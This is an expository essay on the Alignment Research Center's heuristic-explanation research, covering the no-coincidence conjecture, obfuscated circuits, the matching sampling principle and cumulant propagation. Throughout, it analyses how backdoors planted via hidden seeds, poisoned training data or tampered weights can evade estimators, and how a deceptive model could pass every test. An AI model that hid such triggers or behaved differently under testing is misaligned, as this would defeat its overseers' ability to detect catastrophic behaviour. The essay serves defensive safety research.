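Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have. The estimate for a constant should be that constant, and the estimate for a sum should be the sum of the estimates. If someone can prove that X is at least 0, a matching argument should keep the estimate from falling below 0. Irrelevant arguments should not change the estimate, and neither should repeating or reordering the relevant ones. If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate for XY should be the product of the estimates for X and Y. In 2022 they knew of no estimator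 with all six properties, and their own candidate for circuits often returned probabilities below 0 or above 1.

Running a circuit on random inputs is a much easier way to estimate how often it outputs 1, but distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples. Sampling also doesn't explain the result. Christiano and colleagues point out that sampling works just as well on an obfuscated circuit, whereas a proof has to identify the structure that makes the circuit behave as it does. They hope that heuristic arguments will also identify this structure.

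### The conjecture

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, though perhaps not a proof. In 1853, for example, Chebyshev noticed that primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 are slightly more common than primes that leave remainder 1. There is now a good heuristic argument for this, but Christiano and colleagues believe that nobody recognised it for many decades.

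ARC's conjecture is an attempt to make Gowers's principle precise enough to be true or false. It concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate sends different inputs to different outputs, so that the whole circuit does too. Let C be a reversible circuit that takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. C has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. According to the conjecture, there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, called the verifier, that takes a circuit C and an advice string π and meets two conditions:

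- Whenever C has property P, at least one π makes V accept, meaning that V(C, π) = 1, and this π is no longer than some fixed polynomial in the size of C.
- V rejects 99% of random reversible circuits, whatever advice it receives.

The circuit that flips every bit has property P, because it turns n zeros at the end of an input into n ones. A verifier could see this reason without advice, but for more complicated circuits, the advice would describe whatever structure produces the property.

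To see why P would be an extraordinary coincidence in a random circuit, take n = 20. There are 2⁴⁰ inputs of 60 bits that end in 20 zeros, or about a trillion. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle of all 60-bit strings, each of these inputs has a one-in-a-million chance of producing an output that ends in 20 zeros. About a million of them should do so, and the probability that none does is roughly

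(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ),

which for n = 20 is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁵'⁰⁰⁰.

ARC suggests random circuits with n² layers of n gates, where each gate acts on three wires and is equally likely to be any of the 40,320 reversible functions of three bits. For n = 20 there are fewer than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ such circuits, so if P arose only by chance, it would be very unlikely that even one of them had it. The circuits that do, such as the one that flips every bit, must have it because of their structure. A researcher at ARC explained that P was meant to be this improbable because anyone who searches through enough circuits will find some with any merely unusual property.

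The conjecture would be trivially true if circuits were built only from Toffoli gates, which flip one bit when two others are both 1. As a reader of ARC's post pointed out, such a circuit always maps an all-zero input to an all-zero output, so it can't have property P.

### Why ARC chose this property

ARC began with random graphs made of three groups of n points, where points in different groups are connected with probability about 1/√n. Such a graph typically has around n^1.5 triangles, and having well over n^1.75 would be an outrageous coincidence. ARC found that a verifier given short advice could confirm such coincidences in linear time, which is too little time to count the triangles directly. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended this result to polygons and to a matrix quantity called the permanent. ARC decided that these settings were too simple to be interesting and turned to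 circuits.

The first version for circuits used the property that a circuit with one output bit always outputs 1. This failed because a verifier could ignore the advice, run the circuit on some random inputs and accept if every output was 1. Also, many natural kinds of random circuit mostly compute constant functions, so the property was not surprising. ARC then considered circuits that turn 2n bits into n bits and never output all zeros. Random sampling cannot check this property reliably, because an output of all zeros could be too rare to find, but random circuits of this size still tend to be constant. Reversible circuits cannot be constant, so ARC settled on them.

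Strengthening the second condition from 99% to 100% of the circuits without property P would turn the conjecture into the statement NP = coNP, which means that whenever a search problem has no solution, there is a short certificate of that fact. ARC shows this by taking any circuit S with one output bit and building a reversible circuit that takes three n-bit strings x, y and z. The new circuit leaves all three unchanged if S(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z otherwise. An input can violate P only if S(x) = 1, so the new circuit has P exactly when S never outputs 1. A verifier that accepted only circuits with P would therefore provide a short certificate for every such S.

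Like most complexity theorists, ARC's researchers think that NP and coNP are different. If they are right, any verifier that satisfies the conjecture must accept some circuits that don't have property P. ARC shows how this could happen with a circuit that leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n without any discernible structure. Only 2ⁿ strings of 2n bits end in n zeros, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing another string that ends in n zeros. The probability that none does, and so that P holds, is about 1/e, or 37%. Advice that points out the unused bits must be enough for the verifier to accept the circuits in which P holds, so the verifier will probably accept the other 63% as well.

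Acceptance therefore means only that the circuit has some structure that makes P plausible. A customer could not use the verifier to rule out a backdoor. In the construction above, S could be a hidden test for a trigger, and the verifier might accept the circuit even though S outputs 1 on some input.

### Obfuscation hides the explanation without removing it

ARC's post does not mention obfuscation, but the effect of obfuscation on the conjecture follows from the definitions. If somebody obfuscates the circuit that flips every bit, the new circuit still has property P, because obfuscation does not change what a circuit computes. But nobody who inspects the new circuit can see why it has P.

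The person who obfuscated the circuit can still supply short advice, consisting of the original circuit and the obfuscator's random choices. The verifier reruns the obfuscator with the same choices, checks that the result matches the obfuscated circuit gate for gate, and then examines the original, where the reason for P is plain. This takes polynomial time. The advice amounts to an ordinary proof, so it cannot lead the verifier to accept a circuit that lacks P.

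If the original is supported only by a heuristic argument, we also need to check that this procedure does not make the verifier accept too many random circuits. Suppose the original and the random choices together take at least 10 fewer bits to write down than the obfuscated circuit. Then at most one in 1,024 circuits of that size can be an output of the obfuscator, and the verifier stays within its 1% limit as long as it accepts few other random circuits.

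So obfuscation is consistent with the conjecture. But a defender who has only the obfuscated circuit must find the advice, and Christiano and colleagues sketch a proof that this can be infeasible. They compare a circuit that always outputs 1 with one that outputs 0 on a single, secretly chosen input. If iO and suitable one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the circuits' obfuscated forms. An efficient algorithm that could find short proofs that the first circuit always outputs 1 would distinguish them, because no such proof exists for the second.

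Vaintrob, a mathematician who spent about three months at ARC in 2024, made a related point in 2025. Homomorphic encryption lets a program compute on encrypted data, and he wrote that it can give a circuit a surprising property for a reason nobody can check, or even guess, without a secret key. He suggested studying a game in which Alice chooses the reason and Bob tries to recover as much of it as he can.

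Even if the conjecture is true, an attacker could still keep the advice secret. The conjecture would help a defender who can get advice from a source other than the finished circuit, such as a record of how the circuit was produced.

### The seed as an explanation

The hidden-string program gives the wrong answer when G(x) = y, where G turns n-bit seeds into 2n-bit strings and y is a string stored in the program. If y is unrelated to G, each of the 2n bits of G(x) matches the corresponding bit of y with probability ½. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 2⁻²ⁿ chance that a random input is a trigger. Christiano and colleagues use the same method to estimate how likely SHA-256, a real cryptographic function, is to output a string of zeros.

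If a dishonest supplier has set y = G(s), the true probability is about 2⁻ⁿ, because one of the 2ⁿ possible inputs is a trigger. For n = 128, the estimate is about 9 × 10⁻⁷⁸ and the true probability is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. The seed s explains the whole difference. An estimator that receives s as an argument can compute G(s), find that it equals y, and add 2⁻¹²⁸ to its estimate. The check takes a fraction of a second, but finding s from y alone would require breaking the generator.

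A customer without s would get the estimate 2⁻²⁵⁶ and no sign that anything was missing. Assuming that half of all suppliers are dishonest gives ½ × 2⁻¹²⁸, which is 2¹²⁷ times larger. The presumption of independence fails here because someone chose y with G in mind. An estimator that uses only the program cannot account for this, although a person who knows how suppliers behave can.

The example also shows what ARC means by an outrageous coincidence. Christiano and colleagues suggest a rough score for an explanation: the logarithm of the estimated probability given the explanation, minus the explanation's length. Before the seed s is revealed, independence gives a probability of about 2⁻¹²⁸ that some trigger exists, so the score is about −128 bits. With s, the probability is 1, but s is 128 bits long, so the score is still −128.

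By this measure, a planted trigger is not an outrageous coincidence. Nearly 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings y have a seed, and the supplier picked one of those strings. The trigger has an explanation because the supplier started from the seed. We could not have predicted from Gowers's principle that it would have one.

### Circuits that nobody built

An obfuscated circuit can be rebuilt from the original because somebody produced it by an efficient process and could have kept a record of that process. But the conjecture covers every circuit with property P, including circuits that were not produced this way.

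In *Towards general-purpose program obfuscation via local mixing*, Canetti, Chamon and colleagues propose obfuscating reversible circuits of this kind by repeatedly replacing short stretches of gates with others that do the same thing, until the original arrangement is lost. They compare this to a physical system reaching thermal equilibrium. If the number of replacements is polynomial, a list of them can serve as advice, because the verifier can undo them one by one.

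To argue that their approach is secure, Canetti and colleagues consider an ideal version that draws a circuit at random from all circuits of a certain length that compute the same function. Suppose we drew one this way from the long circuits that flip every bit. It would have property P, but we would not get a list of replacements leading back to the simple version, and there may be no such list of polynomial length. ARC's conjecture implies that short advice exists even then. Canetti and colleagues note that nobody has a feasible way to be certain that a given circuit computes even the identity function, which returns its input unchanged.

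The security proof by Canetti and colleagues uses a new assumption, Split-Circuit Pseudorandomness. It concerns a circuit cut into two parts, with a random circuit R added to the end of the first part and the reverse of R added to the start of the second, so that the two additions cancel out. Each part is then replaced with a long random circuit that computes the same thing, and the two are joined. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the result from a long random circuit equivalent to the original. The intuition is that any moderately long stretch of such a circuit looks like random gates. If so, a verifier could not find the reason for property P by examining stretches one at a time, and the advice would have to describe the circuit as a whole. Canetti and colleagues warn that researchers may have no efficient way to refute the assumption even if it is false.

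In 1996 Gowers proved that random reversible circuits of moderate size behave almost like random shuffles on any small set of inputs, and he implicitly conjectured that no efficient algorithm could tell the difference just by querying them. Canetti and colleagues build on this conjecture, and ARC relies on a similar one when it treats a random circuit as a random shuffle. According to a researcher at ARC, if random circuits often had property P, ARC would have to abandon its own conjecture.

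A reader of ARC's post asked why a random circuit with property P should have a short explanation. The researcher replied that ARC had tried this with small circuits, and the structure responsible for P was obvious on inspection. For large circuits, ARC's main reason for optimism is still the intuition behind Gowers's principle. The small circuits are weak evidence because they have little room for structure that is hard to see.

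### Objections, and what Vaintrob changed his mind about

The same researcher said that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. One objection starts from Gödel's work in logic, which implies that some true statements have only astronomically long proofs. Some mathematical patterns also hold for an enormous range of numbers and then break. A critic argued that it would itself be a coincidence if these two phenomena never occurred together. ARC answered that a reason does not have to be a proof. The verifier only has to distinguish circuits that might have property P from random ones.

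Another critic thought that many facts about simple programs, such as one stopping after exactly 100 steps, have no deeper reason. ARC agrees about cases like this, because they are not surprising enough for the conjecture to apply. Ten bits can describe about 1,000 possibilities, so an event with a 1% chance should occur in about ten of them.

The conjecture may be hard to prove or refute. ARC suspects that, if true, it cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out the possibility that some circuit has property P by luck. Counterexamples are also difficult, because if someone exhibited an infinite family of circuits with a single proof that they all have property P, that proof could serve as advice for each of them. A refutation would have to show that every verifier fails on some circuit, without giving a proof of this kind for the circuits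 themselves.

Vaintrob originally criticised heuristic arguments in general. ARC wanted a single formal language that covers both logical proofs and statistical estimates. By the time he left ARC, Vaintrob was convinced that these were separate subjects and that examples like twin primes only happened to involve both. He compared ARC's approach to inferring a joint theory of statistics and cats from the predictable randomness of cats' coats.

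After a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Vaintrob wrote in 2025 that this had been a mistake, because he had missed the role of the no-coincidence principle. A circuit might always output 0 for statistical or logical reasons. For example, if an output bit depends on only three input bits, the chance that it is always 0 is 1/256. For a logical reason, a circuit could output 0 unless it finds a counterexample to a famous unproved hypothesis. A complete list of reasons needs both kinds, so Vaintrob now regards the search for a common language as a real problem.

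He still doubts how far the idea can go. He expects any sufficiently ambitious version of "everything happens for a reason" to be false or unprovable, because of either cryptography or Gödel's results. He also thinks heuristic arguments will help little against deception that relies on cryptographic hardness, such as steganography. He would prefer ARC to study particular systems under specific assumptions instead of trying to overcome every difficulty that logic and cryptography can produce. That preference is reasonable given the obfuscated circuit, where an explanation exists but the defender has no hope of finding it.

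ARC has also become less attached to its 2022 framework. In reply to a similar criticism, one of its researchers defended the search for mathematical explanations but called independence assumptions only a reasonable best guess. He thought ARC had spent too much effort on detailed lists of properties for estimators.

### Changing the 99%

The 99% figure is somewhat arbitrary. A researcher at ARC suspected that the conjecture would still hold if the verifier were allowed to accept only an exponentially small fraction of random circuits. ARC also thinks the advice probably never needs to be much longer than the description of the circuit.

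*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) gives a partial result on the 99%. The proof starts from a weak form of the conjecture, in which the verifier may wrongly accept 1% of the circuits without property P, and improves the verifier in rounds. Under an extra assumption called Reduction-Regularity, each round eliminates at least a fixed fraction δ of the circuits still wrongly accepted. After m rounds the error is at most 0.01 × (1 − δ)ᵐ. If δ is ½, then 14 rounds reduce it from 1% to below one in a million. The computation the verifier needs may grow exponentially with the number of rounds.

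The growth in required resources matters because, as a researcher at ARC pointed out, the number of circuits of a given size is only exponential. If the resources grew in proportion to the number of rounds, the verifier could run enough rounds to eliminate all errors, which would prove NP = coNP. He did not see why Reduction-Regularity should hold, but he found the amplified conjecture plausible if the resources are allowed to grow exponentially.

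### From reversible circuits to neural networks

A trained network predicts its training data far better than a random network would, and ARC regards this as the surprising fact that needs an explanation. The conjecture about reversible circuits does not imply that such an explanation exists. One reader proposed a version for transformers, in which the surprising property is a low average error on text from some random process, and short advice should exist for every transformer with that property. But a verifier can estimate the average error without advice by testing the transformer on a sample of text. ARC gave up its first version for circuits because of the same problem.

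Another reader asked whether ARC would accept the explanation that a network has memorised a compressed table of its training data. A researcher at ARC replied that an explanation would probably contain many such regularities, for example that "Obama" usually follows "Barack". An explanation that counts as short under the conjecture could therefore be about as large as the network itself. ARC says that if the conjecture is false for a reason to do with explanations, rather than a flaw in its wording, it may stop believing that neural networks can be explained in this way and change its research direction.

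## ARC's proposal to build the explanation while the model is trained

ARC conjectures that every surprising behaviour of a neural network has a short explanation. Even if this is true, nobody can efficiently find the explanation for a finished program that an attacker has obfuscated, assuming the usual cryptographic assumptions hold. ARC therefore plans to write the explanation during training, as each piece of structure appears in the weights.

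ARC wants these explanations to estimate how often a model will do something catastrophic. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC imagines a catastrophe detector, a second system that returns 1 if the model's output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The developer trains the model to make a 1 as unlikely as possible, while adjusting the distribution of test inputs to make a 1 as likely as possible. Both steps require estimating the probability of a 1, which may be tiny. Suppose the detector returns 1 only if three conditions hold, each with probability one in a million, and an explanation shows that the conditions are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by random testing would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but about three million runs are enough to estimate the three separate probabilities.

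### The matching sampling principle

A model with weights θ takes two strings of bits, a context c and an input x, and returns a number M_θ(c, x). We want to estimate the average of this number over random x for a given c. The obvious method is to run the model on N random inputs and average the outputs. The expected squared error is then the variance of the output divided by N. If the output is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the variance is ¼, so with 10,000 runs the expected squared error is 0.000025 and the typical error is 0.005.

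ARC conjectures that an estimator with a good explanation can always do at least as well in the same time, and calls this the matching sampling principle (MSP). For every architecture there should be an estimator Q, and for every choice of weights θ there should be an advice string π, no longer than a fixed multiple of the length of θ. For every tolerance ε > 0, Q must meet three conditions:

1. Q runs in time at most a constant multiple of Time(M_θ)/ε², which is the time that 1/ε² runs of the model take.
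2. On average over random contexts, the squared error of Q is no larger than the expected squared error from 1/ε² samples: E_c[(Q(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].
3. Q is mechanistic, which roughly means that it derives its estimate from the structure of the model instead of generalising from examples.

Without the context, π could simply contain the right answer and Q could copy it. The context prevents this because π must work for contexts that nobody has chosen yet, and there are far too many of them for π to contain an answer for each.

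ARC believes the principle because any failure of Q should reveal something that π left out. For example, a circuit with 100 input bits might output 1 on 49% of inputs when a crude argument predicts 50%. Perhaps only 10 of the bits affect the output, and the circuit outputs 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The advice then lists the 10 bits, and Q tries all 1,024 combinations to get the exact answer. Sampling would take about 10,000 runs just to detect the difference from 50%.

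If Q has time for only 512 runs, it can check half the combinations and assume that the other half average 50%. If the circuit's outputs on the 1,024 combinations look like coin tosses, the expected squared error is about 0.00012, compared with 0.00049 for 512 random samples. This improvement is modest, which is why the general principle is only that Q can match sampling. ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks because they have much more structure to exploit.

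### What "mechanistic" means

Without the third condition, the principle would be trivial, because Q could draw samples. The principle therefore depends heavily on what "mechanistic" means, and ARC has no formal definition of the word.

ARC gives an example in which a crude argument suggests that a function of n bits has an average output of 0. Q then runs the function on a hundred inputs, and the output is 1 every time. As a mechanistic estimator, Q must return 100/2ⁿ, because it has computed only a hundred of the outputs and has no argument that the others resemble them. For n = 100, this estimate is about 8 × 10⁻²⁹, whereas someone sampling would conclude that the average is about 1. If the function returns 1 on every input, ARC believes that a short explanation of this exists, but Q may not return 1 until it receives that explanation.

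*A Mike's-Eye View* gives ARC's usual rule of thumb, which is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule applies to parts of a model as well as the whole, so if two neurons are correlated on a hundred samples, Q may not assume that they are correlated in general. The rule is this strict because a deceptively aligned model that recognises tests will pass all of them.

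Random choices are still allowed, as another of ARC's examples shows. Each number counts as +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose we want the average over all numbers up to 2³⁰, and we check 1,000 of them at random and get values that add up to 40. The sampling estimate is 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator that starts by assuming the values are balanced and unrelated returns 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. This is much closer to the truth, because the two kinds of number are very nearly balanced over such a range. ARC concedes that the estimate would have been poor if the assumptions had been badly wrong. It claims only that somebody could then supply an argument that corrects the estimate.

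### An explainer that watches the training run

If the MSP is true, good advice exists, but it is of little use unless someone can find it. ARC therefore has a second version of the principle, called "train and explain". A training algorithm uses random choices r, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, to produce weights θ_r. For every training algorithm, there should be an explainer, an algorithm that receives the same random choices and produces advice π_r. The explainer may take at most a constant multiple of the training time. Q must then meet the error condition on average over r as well as c.

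ARC envisions the explainer running alongside training and updating the advice as gradient descent updates the weights. If this takes as long as training, the developer's computing costs double, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding a catastrophe.

In the hidden-string example, the supplier's procedure for writing the program corresponds to training. When a dishonest supplier picks the seed s, the explainer has access to that step and copies s into the advice, so Q can identify the trigger without anyone having to break the generator.

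ARC also hopes that building the explanation during training will get around indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). The theorems about iO assume that the defender sees only the obfuscated program, so they do not apply to a defender who watched the obfuscation and recorded the original. ARC further believes that watching the training is necessary for any probe that must withstand an adversary.

It is much less clear what advice the explainer should write down. ARC's best guess is that the advice should be a kind of compression. *A Mike's-Eye View* uses the example of AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed determines every weight in the network, but takes a very long time to run. ARC suggests that the advice might consist of this program and a series of longer programs that produce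 the weights faster.

Compression works well on the hidden-string program, because s is half as long as y and regenerates it almost instantly. It works less well if the model begins by applying a one-way function to its own weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* points out in a footnote that the weights might then look random while the function's output has structure that matters. The advice may then have to compress that output instead of the weights.

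ARC has not yet carried out this step for any interesting example, so for now its answer to obfuscation is only a plan for where to look for an explanation. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC does not fully understand "a single non-trivial problem of this type" and that continued failure could be a "huge red flag".

### Who has the training record

Train and explain assumes that the explainer has an honest and complete record of how the weights were produced. A laboratory that trains its own model from scratch can provide one. The plan works well for such a laboratory if it fears that ordinary training will produce a deceptive model, since nobody involved is trying to falsify the record.

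Building the explanation during training does not help someone who buys a finished model. The supplier could deliver advice along with the weights, but the buyer would have to trust it, because ARC does not require Q to be able to check the advice. A dishonest supplier of the hidden-string program could leave out the seed and claim to have drawn y at random. No efficient test would detect the lie, because such a test would break G.

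ARC allows advice that nobody can verify because correct advice may have no short argument to support it. Suppose a training procedure tries millions of random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by pure luck. An explainer that tracked this selection can report the high average, but cannot give a short argument that it is right. ARC considered a version of the MSP in which Q checks the advice and is allowed extra time in proportion to the number of weights. For a model with a trillion weights, that could mean taking a trillion times as long as sampling, which ARC doubts would be practical.

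Victims of poisoned data may not benefit either, even if they run the training themselves, because their record starts after the attacker has prepared the data. Suppose an attacker computes y = G(s), keeps s secret, and slips y into the training data so that the trained model ends up comparing G(x) with y. The record then contains y but not s. Under ARC's formal statement, every training algorithm has an explainer, and the explainer for this algorithm, with its data fixed, could have s built in. The statement could therefore be true even though only the attacker could write the explainer. Gradient descent might struggle to learn such a comparison, to judge by Kaneko's experiments with hard trigger rules, but that difficulty would limit the attacker whether or not the victim had an explainer.

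Even an honest laboratory may lack a full record of a model's training. Companies often start from a base model they trained earlier and continue training it for particular purposes. David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher whose doubts about MAD are discussed above, thought this might make ARC's plan unworkable, because the explainer would have missed the beginning of training. ARC might then have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

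### A trigger too rare to affect the error

Even if the record is complete and the explainer works as intended, the error condition does not guarantee that Q will detect a planted trigger. A short calculation, which is not from ARC, shows this for the hidden-string program.

Let the quantity we want be how often C fires, meaning the probability that C(x) = 1 for a random input x of n bits. If a dishonest supplier stored y = G(s) and s is the only trigger, the probability is 2⁻ⁿ. An estimator that always answers zero has a squared error of (2⁻ⁿ)² = 2⁻²ⁿ. The variance of C(x) is 2⁻ⁿ(1 − 2⁻ⁿ), which is practically 2⁻ⁿ, so the condition permits a squared error of up to ε² × 2⁻ⁿ. Zero is therefore an acceptable answer whenever

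2⁻²ⁿ ≤ ε² × 2⁻ⁿ, that is, whenever ε² ≥ 2⁻ⁿ.

Q has time for 1/ε² runs, so this covers every budget up to about 2ⁿ runs. With n = 128 and a budget of a trillion runs, answering zero gives a squared error about 3 × 10²⁶ times smaller than the condition permits. A budget large enough to rule out answering zero would also let Q find the trigger by trying every input. Averaging over honest and dishonest suppliers does not change this, because it reduces both sides of the inequality by the same factor.

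An estimator that receives s as advice can do better than zero. But an explainer that never recorded s would satisfy the same error condition, so proving the MSP would not by itself guarantee that the advice contains the trigger.

ARC could reply that in its scheme the developer adjusts the input distribution to provoke failures, rather than testing models on uniformly random inputs. If half the inputs are s, then C fires half the time, and both the variance and the squared error of an estimate of zero are ¼. The condition allows a squared error of at most ε²/4, so that estimate fails for every ε below 1.

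A developer who cannot find s cannot put it into the distribution directly. ARC discusses this problem using the example of a model that acts catastrophically when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a published number that nobody has factored. To train this behaviour away without factoring the number, ARC wants to allow distributions that nobody can sample from. For the hidden-string program, one such distribution is a random x for which G(x) = y. It follows from the code that C fires on every such x, so an estimator can deduce this without knowing s. The developer can then train the program to stop flipping its answer in this case, without needing to learn whether a trigger exists.

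This reply works when the program's code shows the comparison. If the attacker has obfuscated the program, the developer has to learn about the comparison from the training record before they can write down the right distribution. The MSP also gives little guidance about distributions that nobody can sample from, because it compares an estimator with sampling.

### Results for networks with random weights

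ARC worked on rare behaviour before it formulated the MSP. In 2024 its researchers estimated how often small transformer language models produce a given rare output. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, a speaker from ARC said that methods with access to the model's internals beat naive sampling. The best ones searched for inputs that led to the output, so they still depended on finding examples. ARC then turned to simpler networks, where it had some hope of proving results.

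The main result so far is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a network in which every layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed function, such as ReLU, to each result. Wu and colleagues study MLPs whose weights are random, as they are at the start of training. They use a particular network's weights to estimate its average output on inputs drawn from a normal distribution, without running the network.

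The method is cumulant propagation. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a probability distribution. The first is the mean and the second is the variance (or the covariance, for two variables). The higher ones are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how a distribution departs from normal. The algorithm has four steps.

1. Write down the cumulants of the inputs. Each input has mean 0 and variance 1, and all the other cumulants are 0.
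2. For each multiplication by a weight matrix, compute the new cumulants from the old ones with an exact formula.
3. For each ReLU, replace the function with an approximating polynomial and compute the new cumulants approximately, keeping only those up to some order K.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every layer, and return the mean of the output.

A small example shows why the higher cumulants matter. Let z and z′ be independent standard normal variables, and let a unit in the next layer receive u = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z′), which has mean 0 and variance about 0.68. An algorithm that tracks only means and variances, and so treats u as normal, estimates the average of ReLU(u) as about 0.33. The true value is about 0.28, and higher cumulants help correct the error. In a wide network, each unit adds up hundreds of such terms, so its input is much closer to normal and the corrections are small.

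Christiano and colleagues introduced cumulant propagation in 2022, and Wu and colleagues found how to make it accurate for wide random networks. Cumulants that involve the same neuron more than once are much larger than the others. When Wu and colleagues left out the adjustments for this, the error no longer fell as the width increased.

Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers, the best version achieves a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε², where n is the network's width. Sampling takes time of order n²/ε², so the new method is faster by a factor of about n once the network is wide enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and values of ε² no larger than about 1/n².

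The experiments used ReLU networks. At width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they started to do worse than sampling when K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The new algorithms often took longer to run than sampling, because the researchers had not seriously tried to optimise the code.

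The results for rare events are the most relevant to catastrophes. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of a network so that it returned 1 if a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. They compared their method, cumulant propagation, with sampling that used about the same number of operations, which was enough for 5,695 samples. Once the probability of a 1 falls below 1/N, estimating it from N samples gives a larger error than guessing zero, for the same reason that zero passed the test in the hidden-string example. Here 1/N is about 0.00018. Cumulant propagation still had a relative error below 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller than that, and it beat every other method they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N.

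That is progress on rare events, but a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁸ is still far larger than the hidden-string trigger's 3 × 10⁻³⁹. The method's claimed accuracy also holds only on average over random weights that nobody has tampered with. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that an attacker can tamper with the random weights of certain networks in a way that no efficient algorithm can detect. An efficient estimator that reads only the weights of such a network cannot give systematically different answers for the clean and backdoored versions, because that difference would reveal the tampering. To distinguish them, it would need advice about where the weights came from.

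Wu and colleagues don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling for very deep random networks. They conjecture that their method's error grows at most like (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. Increasing L from 8 to 32, with n fixed and K = 3, would then multiply the bound by 64.

ARC launched a public contest with the platform AIcrowd to find better algorithms, as described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. Contestants receive the weights of a random MLP of width 256 and must estimate its average outputs within a limited number of operations. The networks in the warm-up round had eight hidden layers. AIcrowd opened the next round in June 2026 and announced it in *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*. According to the blogger jamesrahenry, the networks in this round have 32 layers and the total prize money is over $150,000.

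The rules allow any method, including sampling, though ARC strongly expects the best one to be mechanistic. The contest therefore tests the MSP fairly in a small setting, and a win by a sampling method would count against ARC's expectations. AIcrowd had apparently not announced a final result by early October 2026.

### Results for networks that have learned something

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. The base case is a random network, which needs no advice because training has not yet put any structure into it. The inductive step, which covers almost everything that matters for backdoors, updates the advice after each step of gradient descent.

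ARC's first attempt to build the explanation during training concerns networks with one very wide hidden layer, where the first layer of weights is random and training adjusts only the second. ARC does not expect ordinary cumulant propagation to work here, because training can set the second-layer weights so that the largest cumulants are the high-order ones, which the algorithm throws away.

Instead, ARC treats the network, up to its final activation function, as a polynomial in its inputs. The advice consists of large arrays of its coefficients, which ARC believes an explainer could compute alongside gradient descent. There is room for all of them if the hidden layer has more than 1/ε² units. To produce an estimate, Q has to sum an infinite series of products of these arrays. In 2025, ARC could do this by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, and was looking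 for a faster method for hidden layers that are large but not enormous.

So ARC had an idea of what the advice should contain, but no complete algorithm for using it. In 2026, Wu and colleagues still listed trained networks and networks chosen by an adversary as key challenges. They expect both to require access to the training run or the adversary's selection process.

They also tried using cumulant propagation for training. They trained a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher network of width 16 by applying gradient descent to the estimated error. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples. They suspect that the estimates got worse as the student's weights became less random, which is the problem advice is meant to solve.

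ARC is still far from fully understanding trained networks. For its AlgZoo project, it trained a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters on simple algorithmic tasks. According to 4o4 AI, the largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

### Deciding what to explain

Matolcsi left ARC because he had become very sceptical of the programme. ARC still recommended that its readers look at his criticisms, which he set out in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*. His greatest worry about finding explanations was that the explainer would focus on the wrong things.

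Some facts, such as "Obama" following "Barack", have no explanation inside a language model, so an explainer has to accept them as regularities in the data. But it must not accept "the model behaves nicely when asked to" as another such regularity, because a deceptive model could also behave that way. Matolcsi saw no principled way to distinguish the two cases.

He also pointed out that explaining too much could be as harmful as explaining too little. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has learned no theory that connects them. A better explanation would derive both facts from gravity. An explainer rewarded for good explanations might exhaust its budget rediscovering Newton's laws, which the model never used, before it reached anything to do with deception. At the time, ARC hoped that a suitable scoring rule would direct the explainer's effort,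 possibly by working backwards from a catastrophe detector. Matolcsi knew of no plan for doing this.

Facts about the outside world raise a further difficulty, which also troubled Matolcsi in connection with safe distillation. If a model deals with people, an explanation of its success may have to include what they want and how good they are at getting it. We rely on such reasoning when we expect to find food in a shop without knowing who delivers it. But if the explanation is only that a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond, it would fit an honest guard and a thief equally well. ARC's answer in Matolcsi's time was that the explanation needs to contain only as much information as the model does, and he never understood how to make that precise.

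A researcher who had just returned to ARC, presumably Christiano, answered these objections in 2026. He said that ARC now intends to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system and accept brute facts only about data from an unknown source. In 2025, ARC had thought it might have to treat some logical facts as brute facts, such as that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. He found that frightening because ARC could then also accept "the model tells the truth" as a brute fact. He now expects a good estimator to predict how much losing a queen reduces a model's chance of winning against a given opponent, and to do so more accurately than playing out many games would.

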